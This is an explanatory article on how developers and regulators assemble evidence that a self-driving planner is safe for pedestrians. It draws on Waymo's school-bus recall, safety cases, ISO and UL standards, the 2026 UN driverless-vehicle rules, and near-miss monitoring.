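Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing around it. The bus can hide these children from an autonomous car, but the car doesn't need to predict whether any are there, because the rule applies either way. In October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

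In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, Waymo reported that cars that had recognised they had to stop for a school bus, or had already stopped, could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The company had updated every affected car by then.

The fault resembles the difficulty of deciding when to drive past someone who is standing still, but here the law specifies when the car may go. The rule is simple to state as a temporal property: once the car has stopped for the bus, it stays stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds in. The faulty software would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped.

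The update didn't end the violations. In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the Austin school district complained of five incidents after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, and asked the company to stop driving while buses were loading and unloading. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The article also reports that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

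Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, which proves the repair was incomplete. It may still have reduced the risk at each stopped bus. The faulty releases covered by the recall were current for 11 weeks, while the repaired software has been on the road for a year with a growing fleet. If, for example, the cars broke the rule at 1% of 1,000 stopped buses before the update and 0.3% of 5,000 afterwards, violations would have risen from 10 to 15 even though the risk at each bus had fallen by 70%.

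Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, and later updates may have worked. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and records it.

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said the company's cars had twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have that record and still drive past stopped school buses, because most of these violations happen when no child is in the way. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after each update, and how often they stayed stopped until the lights went off.

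## Assembling the evidence for deployment on public roads

Waymo's fleet has both a low injury count and a record of school-bus violations, so neither is enough on its own to decide whether a planner should be on the road. A developer has to combine road results with simulations, proofs and track tests, usually in a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

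### A safety case for eight streets

Suppose a developer wants to show that planner version 12 does not pose an unreasonable risk to pedestrians on eight named streets, by day, in dry weather and at up to 40 km/h. Each limit removes some work. Because the claim excludes night driving, the developer does not have to show that the car detects people in the dark, but does have to show that it stops driving before dusk.

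"Unreasonable" is the hardest word to define. The developer might require the car to injure pedestrians no more than half as often per mile as human drivers on the same streets. They might also require that, in every known kind of encounter, the car avoid hitting anyone a careful driver would have avoided. Without this second requirement, a planner could meet the injury target while hitting every child who runs out from behind a bus, because children rarely do this. These are choices about how much risk pedestrians should bear, so the safety case should state who made them and why.

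The developer then divides the claim into subclaims that evidence can support directly. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, with the main claim at the top and test reports at the bottom. It also helps to write down defeaters, which are findings that would show that a subclaim is false or that its evidence doesn't support it. Searching for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, the approach that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies to automated cars.

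| Subclaim | Evidence required | What simulation can supply | What must come from elsewhere | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the encounters that occur on these streets | Types of encounter and how often each occurs | Which parts of each logical scenario the runs reached | Recordings from all eight streets, crash records, hazard analysis | New recordings of encounters that fit no scenario |
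| The planner responds safely when it knows where people are | A low failure rate on unseen random cases, and an explanation for every failure a search finds | Nearly all of it | Independent review of the pass criteria and pedestrian models | An avoidable collision, or passes that relied on the pedestrian stepping back |
| Perception detects people in time | Detection delays for different bodies, postures and positions | How much delay the planner can tolerate | Labelled street recordings, and track tests with the real sensors | A child or wheelchair user detected too late |
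| The car does what the planner commands | Braking performance and computing delays, including with worn parts | How much weaker brakes would change the results | Measurements on the real car and tests of its hardware | A longer stopping distance than the simulations allowed for |
| The simulator is accurate enough for this use | Simulated predictions compared with real runs | Repeatability, and agreement with a second simulator | Track tests that nobody used for calibration | A track collision in a case that passed comfortably in simulation |
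| The car copes with faults, collisions and the limits of its ODD | Safe stops, and no harmful movement after hitting someone | Runs that continue after rain starts or after a contact | Hardware fault tests, and drills with remote staff and emergency services | The car drives on in the rain, or moves with a person underneath |
| The developer will notice if the risk is higher than expected | Monitoring, with stop rules set in advance | The expected rate of near misses | Supervised and driverless driving, and audits | A serious event that the monitoring missed |

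Simulation supplies most of the evidence for only one of the seven subclaims, the one about the planner's response. However strong that evidence is, it can't make up for weak evidence for the other six.

For example, suppose a conflict that requires the car to act arises once every 1,000 miles. After 30,000 clean random simulations, the developer puts the planner's failure rate at no more than one in 10,000 conflicts. Perception detects the person too late in one conflict in 1,000, and half of those end in a collision. Together, that gives

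0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0006 collisions per conflict

or 0.6 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, so the developer's target is 0.17. If every collision causes an injury, the car misses the target by a wide margin, and ten times as many clean simulations would only bring its rate down to 0.51.

To meet the target, late detections would have to fall to about one in 7,000 conflicts. By the rule of three, showing this would require about 21,000 independent conflicts with no late detection, which would take more than 800 half-days at the pace of Fremont and colleagues' track tests. Street recordings contain many pedestrians, but few are in danger. Detection may be worst for those who are, such as a child between parked cars, who is both hard to see and close to the car's path.

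If the developer can't meet the target, they can narrow the claim, for example by lowering the top speed or excluding the street with the most parked cars. This is often better than arguing that a weak result supports the original claim.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* includes documented techniques for continuous monitoring and logging among its evidence for operational monitoring. Auditing these documents can show that a company has a way to record near misses, but not that there were few of them.

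End-to-end networks make the table harder to fill in, because testers can't examine the planning separately. A Japanese paper from a UN working group's October 2026 meeting, summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026), raises concerns that people can see little of how such a network makes decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. A developer using such a network would need more evidence from tests of the whole car.

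### What four standards contribute

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. The Uber crash in Tempe is an example, because the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that trigger such weaknesses, and they reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed brake sensor.

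ISO 34502 sets out a process for scenario-based safety evaluation, from choosing scenarios to judging the results. It covers limited-access highways, where people rarely walk. Developers of autonomous vehicles for cities can use the process, but they need to supply their own pedestrian scenarios.

UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, lists the topics that a case should address and common mistakes in arguing it. It calls for independent assessment but doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

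ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a whole ADS. It brings together work on faults, weaknesses in the intended design and cybersecurity, which companies might otherwise do separately. It is a technical specification, which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

None of the four gives a figure for acceptable risk to pedestrians. They help a developer find missing evidence, but following them all wouldn't show that the planner on the eight streets is safe enough. They are more useful early in development. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle that ties the safety argument to the system's requirements, which gives developers a chance to find gaps while they can still change the design.

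### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, have similar safety requirements but take effect in different ways.

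The GTR comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. The GTR doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text. A member that decides it can't do so notifies the UN forum in writing and explains why.

Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Unless too many members object by the end of January 2027, it will be considered adopted and take effect the same day. According to the United Nations notice, it will then apply to every member except those that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date.

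Under the rules, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk from development to daily operation. It must also test the ADS virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and submit a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the text. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

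Simulated results count only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible, through steps like those described earlier. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. In the eight-street example, the developer might have to disclose that the simulator doesn't model wet roads or people who stop halfway across.

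The GTR contains no numerical performance limits. According to the draft quoted by Sidley, the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

The UN's experts are still working on guidance for applying this comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that manufacturers explain how they interpret the standard, with no single approach presumed better. One company might use a driver model like NIEON and another crash statistics. Koopman's objection about approach speed would still apply to NIEON. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

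Other parts of the rules are also unfinished. A British paper for the October 2026 meeting calls the definition of a "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent, and another identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The FIA, the international motoring federation, is right to call the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

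### Where national rules change the evidence

In the EU, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before its maker can sell it. For the eight-street claim, the developer would therefore need results from the EU's fixed pedestrian tests as well as a convincing argument.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The vehicles must also be able to drive legally, so evidence that a vehicle avoids collisions isn't enough if it fails to give way at British pedestrian crossings.

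US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard covers an ADS as a whole. A developer can therefore release an ADS without federal approval of a safety case, but must report certain crashes afterwards. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the GTR into its regulations. NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027, according to its October paper for the UN group.

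California requires evidence in stages, with separate Department of Motor Vehicles permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The department can also suspend permits, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China told the UN working party its national regulation builds on the GTR draft but adds more detailed provisions. A safety case that satisfies the UN text may therefore not be enough in China.

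### Fixed tests and argued safety cases

A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting of the UN texts said they emphasize the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring more than strict pass-or-fail tests (quoted in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Many manufacturers are uneasy about this emphasis. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported adopting the GTR but wanted clearer and more objective requirements.

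The Alliance's best argument is that companies need to know what they must achieve. The January draft doesn't define how to measure a competent and careful driver, or how many scenarios are sufficient, so two assessors could read the same evidence and reach different verdicts. Any competent laboratory can repeat a fixed test, and a company can't argue away a failure.

An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, has rules of this kind. At 50 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 20.8 m behind the vehicle in front, which a program can easily check. But for conditions it doesn't specify, even that regulation uses what a competent and careful driver could do as its standard.

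Pedestrian encounters involve many conditions, and official tests leave out several of them. A company can also tune its planner to a published list of tests. Extending the list would help, but no regulator could list every encounter on every street where a car might drive. With a safety case, the developer has to explain why the tests fit the streets where the car will drive.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the company writes its own. It chooses the evidence and knows far more about it than any reviewer. The Alliance points out that the draft requires an independent review but doesn't say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. The Alliance would allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation. That may be adequate for routine updates, but an external reviewer would be better for a first driverless release, because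 pedestrians have no other way to check evidence that the company keeps private.

The Alliance also objects to detailed requirements for simulator credibility and questions the need for confirmatory tests, which authorities may run to check a manufacturer's results. Some of its complaints are reasonable, such as its objection to documenting the qualifications of individual simulation staff. But objective pass marks are of little use if nobody checks the simulator that produced the results.

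Fixed tests and safety cases work well together. A regulator can use fixed tests as a minimum and refuse approval to any car that hits a clearly visible adult in a standard crossing, however strong its safety case is otherwise. Passing those tests is then one piece of evidence in the safety case. Where a safety case relies on judgement, the developer can still set numerical criteria before seeing the results.

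### How companies decide they have enough evidence

The July 2026 study *In the Driver's Seat* examined how testers make this judgement in practice, through interviews of about an hour each with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Three practitioners were in China, two in Sweden, and one each in Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. The researchers labelled relevant passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes, without starting from a fixed list.

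No participant described a single rule for deciding when testing was sufficient. They used requirements set in advance, coverage, failure rates, certification results and accumulated mileage. Two relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said that time and resources could affect how much testing took place. One participant, a system analyst in Sweden, set out safety arguments in a standard diagram format but still found it hard to decide what counted as "safe enough" at the top of the diagram.

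The team identified 13 challenges. Participants had practical ideas for some, such as using road recordings to expand their scenario collections. They reported no generally effective solution for acceptance criteria or safety arguments.

The study is too small to show how common these difficulties are. The researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through personal or professional contacts, and they didn't inspect any company's test records. No participant was based in the United States, home of the largest driverless fleet discussed here. Still, five of the nine had at least seven years' experience in automated driving, and the participants had no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

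The comments about time and resources are a good reason to set release criteria early. If a team waits until a week before launch to decide how much evidence is enough, the launch date can easily influence the decision.

### Releasing the planner in stages

One participant in the interview study described releases in phases with mileage targets. Staging limits the harm that a mistake in the safety case can do, and each stage can test predictions from the one before. For the eight streets, the stages might look like this:

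| Stage | What happens | Entry criteria | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | A person drives while the planner computes trajectories that the car doesn't follow | The planner passes its regression and held-out simulations | More late detections than the safety case allows |
| Safety driver | The planner drives and a trained person can take over | Track results match the simulator's predictions, and street encounters fit the scenario set | A takeover that, when replayed in simulation, would have ended in an avoidable collision |
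| Small driverless ODD | A few cars drive the eight streets by day | Every subclaim has evidence, an independent reviewer has looked for defeaters, and remote staff have rehearsed a collision | Contact with a pedestrian, or more near misses than the stop rule allows |
| Expansion | The developer adds streets, hours or cars, one change at a time | Near misses have stayed close to the prediction, and the developer has recorded traffic on the new streets | Too many near misses on the new streets, even if the fleet's average is good |

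Shadow running shows how well perception works and how often the planner would have braked for someone who stayed at the kerb. But it is an open-loop test, so it can't show what would have happened if the planner had braked late.

In road tests with a safety driver, the planner's actions affect what happens, but the driver may intervene before the most informative outcomes occur, so counting takeovers is not enough. The developer should also replay each takeover in closed-loop simulation without the intervention, using several plausible pedestrian responses. The Tempe collision showed that the developer must also check that safety drivers are paying attention.

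Driving 50,000 supervised miles without a pedestrian injury crash is almost no evidence that the car injures fewer pedestrians than average human drivers, who would have a 98% chance of doing the same at Waymo's benchmark rate. The supervised miles are more useful for checking the safety case's predictions about detection delays, braking and near misses.

### Monitoring near misses

Near misses are common enough to reveal a problem much sooner than injuries would. Suppose the simulations predict two encounters with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 1.5 s per 10,000 miles. The developer sets a rule that if a block of 10,000 miles contains six or more such encounters, the cars stop driving until engineers have investigated.

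If near misses occur independently and the prediction is correct, this rule will stop the cars unnecessarily in about 1.7% of blocks. If the true rate is three times the predicted rate, the rule has a 55% chance of detecting it in the first block and an 80% chance by the end of the second. In the earlier example, counting injury crashes gave only a 42% chance of detecting a tripled risk over 43 million miles.

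For people waiting at the kerb, the developer should keep a separate count of how often the car passes too fast for the clearance it leaves. The developer can use the kerb formula from earlier to identify these cases, and should also record needless stops.

The car can't log a near miss with someone it didn't detect, and this is the largest gap in near-miss records. If an update makes perception worse, the recorded number of near misses could even fall. The developer should therefore take a random sample of recordings and have people, or a slower and more accurate detector, check them for pedestrians the car failed to detect.

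Near-miss measures also need evidence linking them to harm. A European Commission paper for the October 2026 UN meeting tested some of these measures on SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of ordinary American drivers. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision (TTC) separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance headway, the gap to whatever is ahead, scored 0.883. These results are encouraging for monitoring in general, but they don't show how many pedestrian near misses correspond to one injury. Distance headway is also of little use for someone standing beside the road.

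Official reporting may start too late to provide this kind of warning. According to the Alliance, the UN draft's thresholds include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance considers these thresholds too broad, but a car could pass 20 cm from a child without triggering either. A developer who monitored only reportable events could miss repeated close passes like this.

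GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the UN group's agreement to require images from 7 s before to 7 s after an event that triggers the car's data recorder. At 17 mph, the speed in the Santa Monica collision, a car covers about 53 m in the first 7 s, so investigators could examine the approach as well as the final braking.

### Retesting after a software change

Every software change can invalidate part of the safety case. The Alliance warns that extensive documentation may slow improvements, including safety improvements. Developers can reduce the burden by linking each subclaim to the components it depends on, so that a change reopens only the relevant parts:

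| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Planner costs or constraints | Regression and held-out simulations, needless braking, and track checks if the car now passes closer to people |
| Perception network | Detection delays, the perception-error model, and planner tests with the new errors |
| Brake software or hardware | Stopping distances, delays, and the simulator's vehicle model |
| A new street | Recorded encounters, local traffic law, and scenario coverage |

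These links can be wrong, because a change in one component often affects another. For example, a perception update that reports people sooner but with less certain positions might make the planner brake more often. The developer should therefore run the full regression suite after every change, but can reserve the expensive track and road tests for the subclaims that the change affects.

An update that passes can then go to a small part of the fleet first. At Waymo's recent pace, 5% of the fleet would drive 10,000 miles in about nine hours. A developer with 20 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than three days even if every car had the update. In both cases, the miles should include the streets and times of day where the update is most likely to cause problems, since 10,000 miles at night would reveal little about a change that affects school crossings.

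Repairs need the same treatment as other updates. After the school-bus recall, a useful entry criterion would have been that in every simulated and staged bus encounter, the car stays stopped for as long as the law requires. Once the repair is on the road, even one confirmed violation should reopen the subclaim, because the rule leaves little room for judgement. The developer may then need to keep the cars away from school buses until a new repair passes. Going back to the previous software isn't safe if it has the fault the update was meant to fix.
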